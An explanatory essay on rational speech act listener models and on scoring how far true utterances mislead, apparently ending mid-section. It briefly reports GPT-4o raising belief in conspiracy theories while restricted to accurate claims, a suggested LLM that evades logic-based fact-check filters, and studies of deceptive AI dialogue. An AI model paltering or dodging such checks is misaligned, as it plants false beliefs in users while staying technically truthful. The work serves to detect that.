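# Bayesian and rational speech act listener models for computing the beliefs an utterance induces

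## What it means to compute the belief an utterance induces

A listener model describes mathematically how hearing or reading a sentence changes someone's beliefs about the world. It takes an utterance and some assumptions about the listener, and returns the probability the listener now assigns to each possible state of affairs. Linguists and psychologists developed such models to explain how people routinely understand more than the words strictly mean. The most influential is the rational speech act (RSA) framework, which models speaker and listener as reasoning probabilistically about each other. Because the output is a belief, anyone who knows the facts can compare it with them, so the same models might also measure how far a text misleads its readers, even if every sentence in it is true.

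Suppose Alex has eaten all four cookies on a plate. Someone asks about the cookies, and a flatmate who saw Alex eat them answers, "Alex ate some of the cookies." The person who asked goes to the kitchen expecting to find at least one left. The flatmate's sentence is a stock example in linguistics, and *The Rational Speech Act Framework* (Degen, 2023), a review of the field, uses it to explain the whole approach.

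The flatmate's sentence was true, because "some" literally means at least one, and whoever ate four cookies ate at least one. The flatmate may have meant to mislead in order to cover for Alex, or may just not have bothered to be exact. Either way, the hearer now falsely believes that a cookie remains. Truth, intention and resulting belief vary independently, although ordinary talk about honesty tends not to separate them. For example, a speaker with bad information can say something false in good faith, and a liar whom nobody believes creates no false belief.

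Most definitions of dishonesty concern the sentence and the intention. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) gives the usual definition of lying, which is making a false statement without believing it. The flatmate did not lie by this definition. *Text Analysis in Adversarial Settings* (Gröndahl and Asokan, 2019) defines deception more broadly. A deceives B when A believes a proposition is false and tries to make B believe it, and A need not state the proposition. In the paper's example, Bob wants to know where Jim is. Alice truthfully says she saw Jim in the cafeteria, without mentioning that she also saw him leave. Her attempt to mislead Bob counts as deception even if he doesn't fall for it.

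Paltering is misleading someone with true statements. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes it from lying by commission, where the speaker says something false, and from lying by omission, where the speaker stays silent and leaves a false belief uncorrected. The paper's best-known example is Bill Clinton telling an interviewer in 1998 that "there is not a sexual relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The present tense was accurate because the relationship had ended months before, but many viewers concluded that there had never been one. In a more everyday example, a recruiter who has only one suitable candidate truthfully tells her that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews.

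The flatmate paltered if they were covering for Alex and misled by accident if they were careless, but the hearer forms the same belief either way. A listener model computes only this induced belief, meaning the change in a person's probabilities that an utterance causes. Leaving out intention is a real drawback if the aim is to assign blame, but it is convenient when the speaker is a language model, since philosophers disagree about what it would take for one to intend anything. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, also leaves out intention and tests only for observable misrepresentation, whether through assertion, implicature or selective omission.

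### From "some" to "not all"

The standard account of the hearer's reasoning comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, begins from the observation that talk is normally a cooperative effort. People expect one another to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point, an expectation Grice named the Cooperative Principle. Under it come the maxims, in four categories:

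- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Listeners can use Grice's maxims, which read like advice for speakers, to infer things a speaker has not said. Suppose a driver standing by a stalled car says they are out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so the driver infers that it is, or at least may be, open, although the passer-by did not say so. Grice coined the word "implicature" for this kind of content, and noted that it can be false even when what the speaker said is true.

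Grice's strict definition of implicature requires the speaker to think the hearer can work the implicature out. For measuring beliefs, a looser sense is more useful, in which an implicature is anything a listener infers from an utterance that its literal content does not state, whether or not the speaker foresaw it. The strict definition's other requirement is still important. The listener must be entitled to *presume* that the speaker is following the maxims, or at least the Cooperative Principle, but the speaker can break a maxim while that presumption stays in place.

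A speaker can break a maxim openly or quietly. A philosophy teacher, writing a reference for a pupil who wants an academic job, praises only the pupil's English and regular attendance. The teacher so obviously says too little that the reader infers the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice called this flouting. The flatmate's answer also gives too little information, but the hearer has no way to notice. Grice remarked that a speaker who quietly violates a maxim in this way "will be liable to mislead".

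With the maxims in hand, linguists usually lay out the step from "some" to "not all" as follows, here in a paraphrase of Degen's version:

1. The speaker said "some", although "all" would have been relevant and more informative.
2. A speaker who knew that Alex ate all of the cookies would have said so.
3. The speaker knows whether Alex ate all of them.
4. So Alex did not eat all of them.

Step 2 applies the maxim of Quantity. Step 3, the competence assumption, is easy to overlook, but without it the listener can conclude only that the speaker was in no position to say "all". In Grice's example of this weaker inference, two people are planning a holiday in France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other says somewhere in the South of France. The answer is less informative than the asker needs, so the asker naturally infers that the speaker doesn't know the town.

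In the flatmate's case, steps 1 and 3 are correct, because the flatmate could have said "all" and did know. Step 2 fails because the flatmate held back despite knowing. The hearer reasoned correctly from a false belief about the speaker. According to *Truthfully Misleading* (2021), speakers who mislead with an underinformative truth can later say that the hearer misunderstood, that their words were literally true, or that they said so little because they knew no more. The last excuse amounts to denying step 3.

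The derivation falls short as an account of what people actually come to believe because it is all or nothing. If the premises hold, the implicature arises, and if one of them fails, it does not. As Degen points out, such an account cannot represent a hearer who is fairly sure that a cookie remains, or a speaker who probably would have said "all". Yet experiments keep finding that people differ in how readily they draw the inference. A model must therefore represent degrees of belief if it is to measure how much an utterance misleads.

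### Belief as a set of probabilities

Degen's example has five possible states of the world: Alex ate 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 cookies. Before anyone speaks, the listener gives each state a probability, and together these probabilities form the prior. With no idea about Alex's habits, a listener might give each state 0.2. After the utterance the listener holds new probabilities, the posterior. Bayes' rule takes one to the other:

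P(state | utterance) = P(utterance | state) × P(state) ÷ P(utterance)

The first term on the right, the likelihood, is the probability of the utterance if that state were the true one. P(utterance) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all states, and dividing by it makes the posterior add up to 1.

The first listener only rules out states in which the sentence is false, so the likelihood of "some" is 0 if Alex ate nothing and 1 otherwise. Multiplying by the prior leaves 0.2 for each of the four remaining states, or 0.8 in total, and 0.2 ÷ 0.8 is 0.25. The probability that Alex ate all four has therefore risen from 0.2 to 0.25, so by this calculation the flatmate's remark brought the listener slightly closer to the truth.

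That is not what happened to the person who went to the kitchen. The likelihood for the last state was wrong, because someone who saw Alex eat all four cookies would usually say "all". Suppose the hearer thinks such a person would say "some" only one time in ten, but would always say "some" after seeing Alex eat one, two or three. Then the last state contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, the other three contribute 0.2 each, and the total is 0.62. The posterior for "all four" is 0.02 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.03, so the hearer is now roughly 97% confident that a cookie remains.

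A single number, the one in ten, replaces steps 1 to 3 of the classic derivation. If it were zero, the posterior would also be zero, which is the classic "not all". Any value above zero gives an implicature of some definite strength. *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework*, a philosophical introduction to these models, describes the hearer as updating on the fact that the speaker chose these words, not just on what the words mean. The hearer needs no explicit chain of reasoning. The one in ten is invented, but RSA calculates the corresponding number from a model of how speakers choose what to say.

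### Why true sentences need a listener

Automated fact-checking mostly works on sentences. Some systems use a language model to translate a claim into formal logic, then test whether it follows from premises known to be true. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that this cannot catch misleading claims, even when the logic works perfectly. Suppose a database holds one verified fact, that tariffs for France will go up 10%. The claim that tariffs for "either France or some other European countries" will go up 10% follows from it, because in logic "A" entails "A or B". But a reader will think that other countries' tariffs may rise too, which nothing in the database supports. The same fact also entails that *if* interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%, and most readers would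 infer from this that a rate cut would prevent the increase.

These examples look contrived, since someone trying to mislead would probably prefer a plain assertion, which is more persuasive than a claim built from logical connectives. Chan and colleagues reply that a language model optimised to get past a logic-based filter could learn to produce such claims, though they report no system doing so. They also give a more ordinary example that doesn't involve an adversary. Writing that John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her suggests that the fight came first and helped cause the decision. If John had made up his mind beforehand, the sentence is misleading even though everything it states is true. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods in fact-checking, accepts the objection as a real limit on what those methods can do, but adds that it has less force for arithmetic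 claims. Checkers do very well on those claims. One system for financial statements accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the methods it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

Experimental evidence suggests that accurate claims can still strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate study with 818 participants, they also told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.55 points. Requiring true statements removed most of the effect, which is a good reason to keep checking them, but some of the effect remained. False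 claims could explain part of the remainder, since 5.9% of the model's checkable claims in favour of the theories were still false. But in the quarter of that study's conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by about 5 points. Costello and colleagues call misleading people with accurate claims paltering, and note that fact-checkers cannot flag a claim that is technically accurate.

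Others who study AI text have come to similar views. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists paltering among the kinds of disregard for truth it looks for in language models' output. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026) compares the interpretation a reader is likely to form with the one the evidence warrants. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), people rated 60 AI dialogues for deceptiveness. Their ratings correlated better with how far the listener's beliefs had moved from the facts (0.79) than with the number of false statements (0.61).

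All of this requires a way to find out what a reader would infer. Chan and colleagues propose asking a language model to list the likely inferences and then checking each one. That may well work, but if two people disagree about the list, they have nothing to inspect. A formal listener's assumptions are written down, so someone who thinks the flatmate's remark is harmless can point to the number they would change, such as the prior or the one in ten. *Exploring the Rational Speech Act framework* makes a related point about linguistics, that some derivations in Grice's style cannot be reproduced by Bayesian updating, and that trying to reproduce them reveals assumptions nobody had stated.

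### What the modeller has to choose

Every listener model needs four assumptions, even if it states them explicitly. One is the listener's level, which is how far the listener reasons about the speaker. In the cookie example, the listener who only ruled out false states gave "all four" a probability of 0.25, while the listener who considered why the speaker said "some" gave it 0.03. In principle the reasoning could go on forever, with the listener thinking about what the speaker thinks the listener thinks, so the modeller has to stop it somewhere.

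The modeller must also choose the alternatives, the other things the speaker could have said. So far these have been "all" and "none". If "two" and "three" are also available, a speaker who saw Alex eat two or three cookies has a more precise word than "some", so the likelihood of "some" falls for those two states. Degen cites experiments in which people found "some" a less natural description of small sets when number words were available.

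The induced belief also depends on the listener's prior. Degen imagines a listener who knows that Alex, given a plate of cookies, will almost certainly finish it. Hearing "some" makes this listener less confident that all the cookies are gone, but that remains the most likely state. The same words from the same speaker would mislead this listener much less than they misled the one who went to the kitchen.

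The last choice is how much the listener trusts the speaker. When Abdulhai and colleagues need to model a listener, they explicitly assume a naive one, who gives whatever the speaker asserts a fixed high probability of being true. Basic RSA assumes that the speaker wants to inform, and *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026) describes that assumption as the framework's most limiting idealisation. A hearer who suspected the flatmate of covering for Alex would put the probability of the flatmate saying "some" after seeing Alex eat all four cookies higher than one in ten. If the hearer were certain that the flatmate would still say "some", that likelihood would be 1, and the probability that Alex ate all four would return to 0.25, the same value as for the listener who doesn't reason about the speaker.

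## The literal listener, the pragmatic speaker and the pragmatic listener

So far, the one-in-ten chance that someone who saw Alex eat all four cookies would say "some" has been a guess. RSA replaces the guess with a calculation based on an idea from game theory. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis described signalling games, in which a sender knows the state of the world and a receiver does not. The sender sends a message, the receiver acts on it, and both do well if the action suits the state. Lewis wanted to explain how messages with no prior meaning can come to communicate something. Linguists instead need to explain how people understand more than the existing meanings of messages contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Optimality-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to Implicature*, Prashant Parikh's 1988 dissertation was the first systematic attempt to apply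 game theory to this problem. Parikh's players use sentences with ordinary meanings and say only true things.

Parikh looked for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own. These games often have several equilibria. For example, "John killed the sheriff" suggests an ordinary killing, while "John caused the sheriff to die" suggests something more roundabout, perhaps an accident. In one equilibrium the sentences have these meanings, but in another the meanings are swapped, so the theory needs a further principle to choose between them.

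From about 2006, several linguists built their accounts on an imaginary listener who takes every sentence literally. Suppose everyone knows that between one and four children came to a party, and each number word literally means "at least" that number. If exactly three came, a literal listener has a one in two chance of guessing so after hearing "three", one in three after "two", and one in four after "one", while "four" would be false. A speaker who knows that three came will therefore say "three", and a listener who understands this will conclude that exactly three came. The conclusion is certain because the speaker and listener are assumed to always make the best choice.

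*Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012, in *Science*) kept this structure but made the speaker's choices probabilistic. The speaker picks out one object with a single word, and prefers words that fit fewer of the objects in view. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through an example with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, where the speaker says "blue". If the speaker means the blue circle, "circle" is twice as good a word as "blue" because it fits one object instead of two, so the speaker says "blue" a third of the time. If the speaker means the blue square, "blue" and "square" are equally good, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. A listener who considered the objects equally likely beforehand now gives the blue square a probability of 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3),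 or 0.6, even though the literal meaning of "blue" fits both blue objects equally well. Researchers can compare this probability directly with people's guesses in an experiment.

### The three formulas

In Degen's cookie game, each of the five states again has a prior probability of 0.2. The speaker knows which state is true and can say that Alex ate none, some or all of the cookies.

The literal listener, L0, only rules out the states in which the utterance is false:

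L0(s | u) = T(u, s) × P(s) ÷ Σ [T(u, s′) × P(s′)]

s is a state, u is an utterance, and L0(s | u) is the probability L0 gives to s after hearing u. T(u, s) is 1 if u is true in s and 0 if it is false, and P(s) is the prior. The sum, Σ, runs over every state s′. After "some", L0 gives each of the four remaining states a probability of 0.25. After "all", it gives the four-cookie state a probability of 1.

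Degen prints this formula without the division, although later steps of the example depend on the division. Without it, "some" and "all" would both give the four-cookie state a value of 0.2, and a speaker who had seen Alex eat all four would have no reason to prefer "all". Degen also stresses that L0 is a device for bringing literal meaning into the calculation, and that using it doesn't require believing such listeners exist. Modellers differ over whether L0 should share the real listener's prior. *Introducing the Rational Speech Act framework*, a chapter of a web textbook, recommends giving L0 a prior that is equal across states, whatever the real listener believes. This makes no difference in the cookie game, where the real listener's prior is already equal.

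The pragmatic speaker, S1, chooses an utterance by considering its effect on L0:

S1(u | s) = exp(α × U(u, s)) ÷ Σ exp(α × U(u′, s))

U(u, s) = ln L0(s | u) − C(u)

S1(u | s) is the probability that the speaker says u when the true state is s. U is the utility of the utterance, or how well it serves the speaker. It rises with the probability that L0 gives to the true state and falls with the cost C(u), the effort of saying u. The sum runs over the alternatives u′, the utterances the speaker could have chosen, including u. Alpha (α) sets how reliably the speaker picks the one with the highest utility. If u is false in s, L0 gives s a probability of zero. The natural logarithm, ln, goes to minus infinity as a probability approaches zero, and exp of minus infinity is zero, so this speaker never says anything false.

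Degen sets alpha to 1 and all costs to 0. The exp and the ln then cancel, and the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability L0 would give the true state after hearing it. If Alex ate all four, that probability is 1 for "all" and 0.25 for "some". Dividing each by their sum, 1.25, gives 0.8 and 0.2, so the speaker says "some" one time in five. If Alex ate one, two or three, "some" is the only true utterance, so the speaker always uses it.

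The same formula contains most of Grice's maxims. It can be rearranged so that S1(u | s) is proportional to (L0(s | u) × exp(−C(u))) raised to the power alpha. If all states have equal prior probability, L0(s | u) is zero when u is false in s, and otherwise one divided by the number of states in which u is true. Scontras and colleagues match being true with Quality, fitting few states with Quantity, and having a low C(u) with Manner. Raising alpha strengthens the preference for utterances that are informative and have a low C(u), but it doesn't affect the ban on false ones. Scontras and colleagues compare this to the special status Grice gave Quality.

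Finally, the pragmatic listener, L1, applies Bayes' rule to this speaker:

L1(s | u) = S1(u | s) × P(s) ÷ Σ [S1(u | s′) × P(s′)]

This is the same calculation as in the earlier cookie example, with S1 in place of the guess. For "some", the states with one, two and three cookies contribute 0.2 each, and the four-cookie state contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The total is 0.64, so the probability of four cookies is 0.04 ÷ 0.64 = 0.0625.

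| Cookies Alex ate | Prior | L0 after "some" | Probability that S1 says "some" | L1 after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2 or 3 (each) | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3125 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.0625 |

L1 therefore assigns a probability of about 94% to a cookie remaining, compared with 97% under the guess of one in ten.

S1 is the listener's model of a speaker, and real speakers may be quite different. Goodman and Frank note in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* that listeners assume, perhaps optimistically, that speakers are rational, and that how rational speakers really are is a separate question. S1 sometimes says "some" after watching Alex finish the plate, but only out of imprecision. L1 does not account for a flatmate who says it to cover for Alex.

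### Alpha, cost and further rounds

In the four-cookie state, the speaker's odds of saying "some" instead of "all" are 0.25 to the power alpha. At an alpha of 4, the odds are 1 in 256, so S1 says "some" with probability 0.0039, and L1's probability that Alex ate all four falls to about 0.0013. As alpha grows without limit, the speaker always picks the best utterance and L1's probability goes to zero. At an alpha of 0, the speaker picks at random. If we still exclude false utterances, the speaker says "some" half the time in the four-cookie state, and L1's probability is 0.14. This is lower than L0's 0.25 even though the speaker isn't trying to be informative. "Some" is still evidence against four because the speaker has two true utterances to choose from when Alex ate four cookies, but only one when Alex ate two.

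L1 is about 94% confident that a cookie remains when alpha is 1, and 99.9% confident when alpha is 4. These two listeners would be hard to tell apart in the kitchen, but if Alex did eat everything, the first gives the truth almost fifty times as much probability as the second. Any measure based on that probability will depend heavily on alpha, which is often chosen for convenience. Frank and Goodman, for example, set it to 1 to get a standard rule from the psychology of choice.

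Cost can weaken the implicature. It can represent utterance length, the difficulty of retrieving a word, or anything else that makes some utterances harder to produce regardless of what they mean. "All" is no harder to say than "some", so a cost of zero is reasonable here. If "all" had a cost of 1, its weight in the four-cookie state would drop from 1 to exp(−1), or 0.37. S1 would then say "some" 40% of the time in that state, and L1 would give "all four" a probability of 0.12, because the speaker might have chosen the weaker word to save effort.

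The reasoning can continue with a second speaker, S2, who chooses utterances for their effect on L1, and a second pragmatic listener, L2, who interprets S2. Since L1 assigns the four-cookie state a probability of only 0.0625 after "some", S2 says "some" in that state with probability 0.0625 ÷ 1.0625, about 0.059. L2's probability that Alex ate all four is then about 0.019. Raising alpha to 2 and keeping to one round gives exactly the same figure, so we could not tell from someone's response to "some" whether they had reasoned further or merely expected a more careful speaker. Goodman and Frank describe the evidence on how many rounds people go through as mixed.

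*Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference* (Bergen, Levy and Goodman, 2015) shows that each round must strengthen the inference. It uses a smaller game in which either all the students passed a test or some but not all did, each with probability 1/2. If a listener gives "all passed" a probability of p after hearing "some", the next listener gives it p ÷ (1 + 2p), which is always less than p but never zero. Starting from 1/2, the probability falls to 1/4, 1/6, 1/8 and so on.

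The first pragmatic listener in the student game therefore gives "all" a probability of 0.25, four times that in the cookie game, with alpha at 1 and no costs in both. The words "some" and "all" have the same meanings in the two games, but the priors differ. Bergen and colleagues put every partial result into a single state with a probability of one half, whereas Degen treats one, two and three cookies as separate states with a combined probability of 0.6. Merging Degen's three states would change nothing as long as the merged state kept the 0.6. But a modeller who merges them and then makes the remaining states equally likely has changed the prior, perhaps without noticing.

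### What the question was, what the speaker knew, what the words mean

The basic model assumes that the speaker wants to convey the exact state. Often a speaker only wants to answer a particular question, which linguists call the question under discussion. To model this, the modeller groups together states that give the same answer, and the speaker then cares only about the total probability L0 assigns to the group containing the true state.

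If someone asked, "Did Alex eat any of the cookies?", the answer would be yes if Alex ate at least one, and L0 is certain of that after either "some" or "all". The two utterances are then equally useful when Alex ate all four, so the speaker says "some" half the time, and L1, on hearing "some", gives "all four" a probability of 0.14. If the question was "Did Alex eat all of the cookies?", "all" is again more informative than "some", and the probability is again 0.0625. A listener who considers the two questions equally likely ends up at about 0.10. The flatmate's remark is therefore more misleading as an answer to the second question than to the first.

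These figures also assume that the speaker says only true things. The formula in the basic model guarantees this, but without this assumption, a speaker who cares only about the answer to "any?" could just as well say "all" after Alex ate two, because L0 would still get the answer right. L1 would then infer nothing from "some" beyond its literal meaning, and would return to 0.25.

This loophole is useful for other kinds of talk, such as exaggeration. Scontras and colleagues describe a model in which someone claims to have paid a million dollars for a coffee. If the question is how the speaker feels about the price, the claim is a good answer, since anyone who paid that much would be upset. The listener knows that coffee never costs a million dollars, and jointly infers the state and which question the speaker is answering. The listener concludes that the speaker is complaining and that the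 coffee probably cost more than usual.

A second extension drops the assumption that the speaker knows the state. An unsure speaker chooses the utterance with the highest expected utility, averaged over the states they think possible. Scontras and colleagues show that, apart from utterance cost, this is equivalent to bringing the listener's probabilities as close as possible to the speaker's own, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. In their example, a speaker sees an empty plate with pizza crumbs on John's desk and says that John ate some of the pizza. John may have eaten the whole pizza, but the speaker can't say so without seeing the box.

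In the cookie game, a flatmate who saw only crumbs and thinks one, two, three and four equally likely always says "some", because "all" might be false. A listener who knows that the flatmate saw only crumbs gives "all four" a probability of 0.25, so there is no implicature. A listener who thinks it equally likely that the flatmate saw only crumbs or saw everything expects "some" in the four-cookie state 60% of the time, the average of 1 (crumbs) and 0.2 (everything), and gives "all four" a probability of 0.17. The model thus makes the competence assumption from the classic derivation a matter of degree.

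The third extension concerns the meanings of words and addresses a failure of the basic model. "John can finish the homework" and "John has the ability to finish the homework" are plausibly true in the same circumstances, yet the longer sentence tends to suggest that John won't finish it. Bergen and colleagues prove that the basic model cannot produce this difference, however many rounds it includes. L0 interprets the sentences identically, so the speaker's only reason to prefer one is its utterance cost. The extra cost makes the longer sentence rarer by the same factor in every state, and that factor cancels when the listener divides by the total. Under basic RSA, a text that misleads through a wordy phrase like this would therefore look no worse than one with the plain phrase.

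To explain why a longer phrase suggests an unusual case, Bergen and colleagues model a listener who is unsure exactly what the speaker means by each expression and infers the meaning and the state of the world together. A speaker is most likely to bother with the longer phrase if it applies specifically to the unusual case, so the listener considers that case more likely. Listeners can interpret vague words in a similar way. "Heavy" might mean heavier than some threshold, and the listener infers the threshold and the weight at the same time, which is why "heavy" suggests a greater weight for an elephant than for a backpack.

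Suppose the listener in the cookie example considers it equally likely that the speaker uses "some" to mean "at least one" or "at least one but not all". When all four cookies have been eaten, S1 says "some" one time in five with the first meaning and never with the second. The average is one in ten, the same as the earlier guess, so L1 again gives "all four" a probability of about 0.03.

### Implicature as a matter of degree

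In RSA, the implicature from "some" to "not all" is a shift in probability, whereas on the classic view it is either present or absent. At any finite alpha, the listener leaves some chance that Alex ate everything. Scontras and colleagues suggest measuring the shift as the probability the listener assigns to a state after reasoning about the speaker, minus the probability they would assign from the literal meaning alone. For the four-cookie state this is 0.0625 − 0.25, or about −0.19, and the one-, two- and three-cookie states gain about 0.06 each. They would say that an utterance implicates the negation of whatever loses probability. By this definition, a listener can draw the implicature and still think the negated state likely, for example if they know that Alex always finishes the plate.

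Informativeness is also a matter of degree in RSA. On the classic view, "all" is stronger than "some" because it entails "some", however many cookies there are. In the cookie game with n cookies, an equal prior, an alpha of 1 and no costs, the probability of "all" after hearing "some" is 1/n for L0 and 1/n² for L1. The L1 probability is therefore 0.11 with three cookies and 0.01 with ten. Degen points out that the implicature should be stronger when there are more cookies. When she wrote her review, she believed nobody had tested this prediction in detail.

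The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests that people may compute very common implicatures routinely, ignoring context, and that a modeller could imitate this with a higher alpha and more rounds. Schwarz often sets alpha to infinity, which makes the results easier to interpret but less realistic.

Some linguists reject the probabilistic account. In *Notes on iterated rationality models of scalar implicatures*, Fox and Katzir (2020) contrast models like RSA with an older approach in which people compute implicatures from logical relations between sentences, such as entailment, without using probabilities. In the version published in 2021, they also raise the issue of whether implicatures are sensitive to priors. They defend a grammatical theory, which Asherov, Fox and Katzir (2021) summarise in *Reference games and the nature of exhaustification*. On this theory, a sentence can contain a silent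 counterpart of "only". "Alex ate some of the cookies" can then mean that Alex ate only some of them, which entails that Alex did not eat all of them.

The dispute affects what counts as paltering. If the flatmate meant the sentence with the silent "only", it was false and they told an ordinary lie, but if they meant it without, it was true and misleading. The listener may not know which reading the speaker intended, so even a grammatical theorist needs some account of how listeners choose. Degen describes a model by Franke and Bergen that combines the approaches, in which grammar supplies the possible readings and the listener chooses between them by RSA-style reasoning. The model explained one set of human judgments about implicatures inside complex sentences better than either approach did alone.

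## Turning a listener's posterior into a score for misleading text

A listener model returns a probability for each state, and a score has to reduce these probabilities to one number. Suppose again that Alex ate all four cookies and the flatmate says, "Alex ate some of the cookies." L0 and L1 both assign each state a prior probability of 0.2. How far the sentence misleads them depends on which of their beliefs we count and what we compare those beliefs with.

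### Three ways to score one sentence

The log score is the logarithm of the probability a listener gives to the true state. It is zero for a listener who is certain of the truth, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. The change in log score shows whether an utterance helped. L0's probability for the true state rises from 0.2 to 0.25, so the change is ln(0.25 ÷ 0.2), or +0.22. L1's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.0625, a change of −1.16. The same true sentence therefore counts as informative for one listener and misleading for the other. Computing a single score requires choosing one listener model as the reference reader and using its posterior.

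A second measure is the change in belief in a chosen false proposition. The person who went to the kitchen cared about whether a cookie remained. L0's belief that a cookie remained falls from 0.8 to 0.75, and L1's rises to 0.94.

The third measure is the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts. We can assign probability 1 to the true state and 0 to the others, then add up the absolute differences from the listener's probabilities. Squaring the differences before adding them gives the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. If the states have a natural order, as numbers of cookies do, we can instead take the average distance between each possible number and the true number, weighted by the listener's probabilities.

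| When Alex ate all four | Before | L0 after "some" | L1 after "some" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score (higher is better) | −1.61 | −1.39 | −2.77 |
| Belief that a cookie remains | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.875 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Average error in cookies | 2 | 1.5 | 1.875 |

By the last measure, the sentence helps even L1. "Some" rules out the state furthest from the truth, in which Alex ate nothing, and this gain slightly outweighs the loss from L1 assigning less probability to Alex having eaten four. The sentence might help someone deciding how many cookies to bake, but it would mislead someone hoping to find one on the plate.

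The measures can also conflict when the flatmate has done nothing wrong. Suppose Alex ate three cookies, and "some" was the only true thing the flatmate could say. L1's probability for three rises from 0.2 to 0.3125, a gain of 0.45 in log score. But L1's probability for the false claim that Alex ate at most two also rises, from 0.60 to 0.625. A visitor who wanted two cookies would be a little more likely to go to the kitchen and find too few.

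Alpha affects some scores far more than others. If Alex ate all four cookies, raising alpha from 1 to 4 hardly affects L1's belief that a cookie remains, but it takes the change in L1's log score from −1.16 to −5.04.

### Less accurate than what?

A score can also compare the listener's beliefs with those another message would have produced, rather than with the prior. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, calls a message deceptive if another available message would have left the receiver with beliefs closer to the truth. More exactly, the beliefs the message produces must be a mixture of those closer beliefs and beliefs that give the truth zero probability. If the flatmate had said "all", L0 would have been certain of the truth. L0's actual beliefs after "some" are one quarter that certainty and three quarters an even spread over one, two and three cookies. By this definition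 "some" deceives even L0, although it made L0's beliefs more accurate than its prior.

Sobel rejects the prior as a baseline partly because a speaker may then have no way to avoid deceiving. Under Sobel's baseline, a speaker always has a way, because some available message leads to beliefs that no other message improves on. If Alex ate three, "some" is not deceptive, since "none" and "all" would both rule out the truth. Adding "three" to the alternatives would make "some" deceptive. This baseline seems too strict to be useful alone for ordinary text, where a writer could nearly always have said more. The prior is more lenient, since a writer can pass by telling readers slightly more than they knew.

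The choice of measure also depends on what the reader will do with the belief. Sobel distinguishes deception from damage, which is a worse outcome for the receiver, but shows how the two are connected. For example, if the receiver gains only by identifying the exact state, a deceptive message never leaves them better off than the alternative would have. UC Irvine's *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception* (2024), the announcement of a talk by Sobel, extends this to a family of definitions, each matched to the kinds of preferences for which deception and harm coincide. Similarly, a score based on the average error in cookies suits a reader who loses more the further off their estimate is.

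Philosophers have reached similar measures while trying to explain deception in animals. Brian Skyrms proposed that a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of any false one. Fallis and Lewis object to this in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* with an example in which someone hides a ball under one of three cups. You turn over the third cup and find nothing, so the probability that the ball is under each of the other two rises from one in three to one in two. One of those two possibilities is false, so Skyrms's rule counts what you saw as misleading, even though you have only learned something true. Oddly, the rule can also count both a shift in probabilities and its exact reversal as misleading.

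The three-cookie case works in much the same way. "Some" rules out zero and makes four unlikely, and the probability this frees up is split equally among one, two and three. Belief in "at most two" rises only as a side effect. Fallis and Lewis would say the sentence isn't misleading, because it makes the listener's probabilities more accurate overall. I think that is right about the sentence, but it does little to help the visitor who wanted two cookies.

 

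Fallis and Lewis accept either the log score or the Brier score as a measure of accuracy because the two agree in all their examples, but the scores can disagree. A commenter on *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online essay about the same problem, imagines someone looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses are helpful, the rest are hostile, and everyone knows this. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The seeker's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, since the witness may be hostile, so the log score improves. But the probability for south rises to 2/3, and the seeker walks the wrong way. The Brier score gets worse, from 0.75 to 0.89, because it also penalizes concentrating the remaining probability on one wrong answer.

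### Belief misalignment in AI dialogues

Abdulhai and colleagues applied a distance measure to conversations between AI agents in four tasks. In one, a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. The seller knows five facts, such as whether the house has a garage and whether the neighbourhood is quiet. In the others, a nutritionist advises a patient, a charity worker asks for a donation, and two negotiators divide books, hats and balls.

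Their naive listener takes each stated fact to be true with probability 1 − ε, for a small ε. If ε is 0.1 and the prior is 50%, a buyer who hears that the house has a garage becomes 90% confident that it does, whether or not it's true. If the seller never mentions a garage, the naive buyer stays at 50%, while a pragmatic buyer might wonder why the seller left it out.

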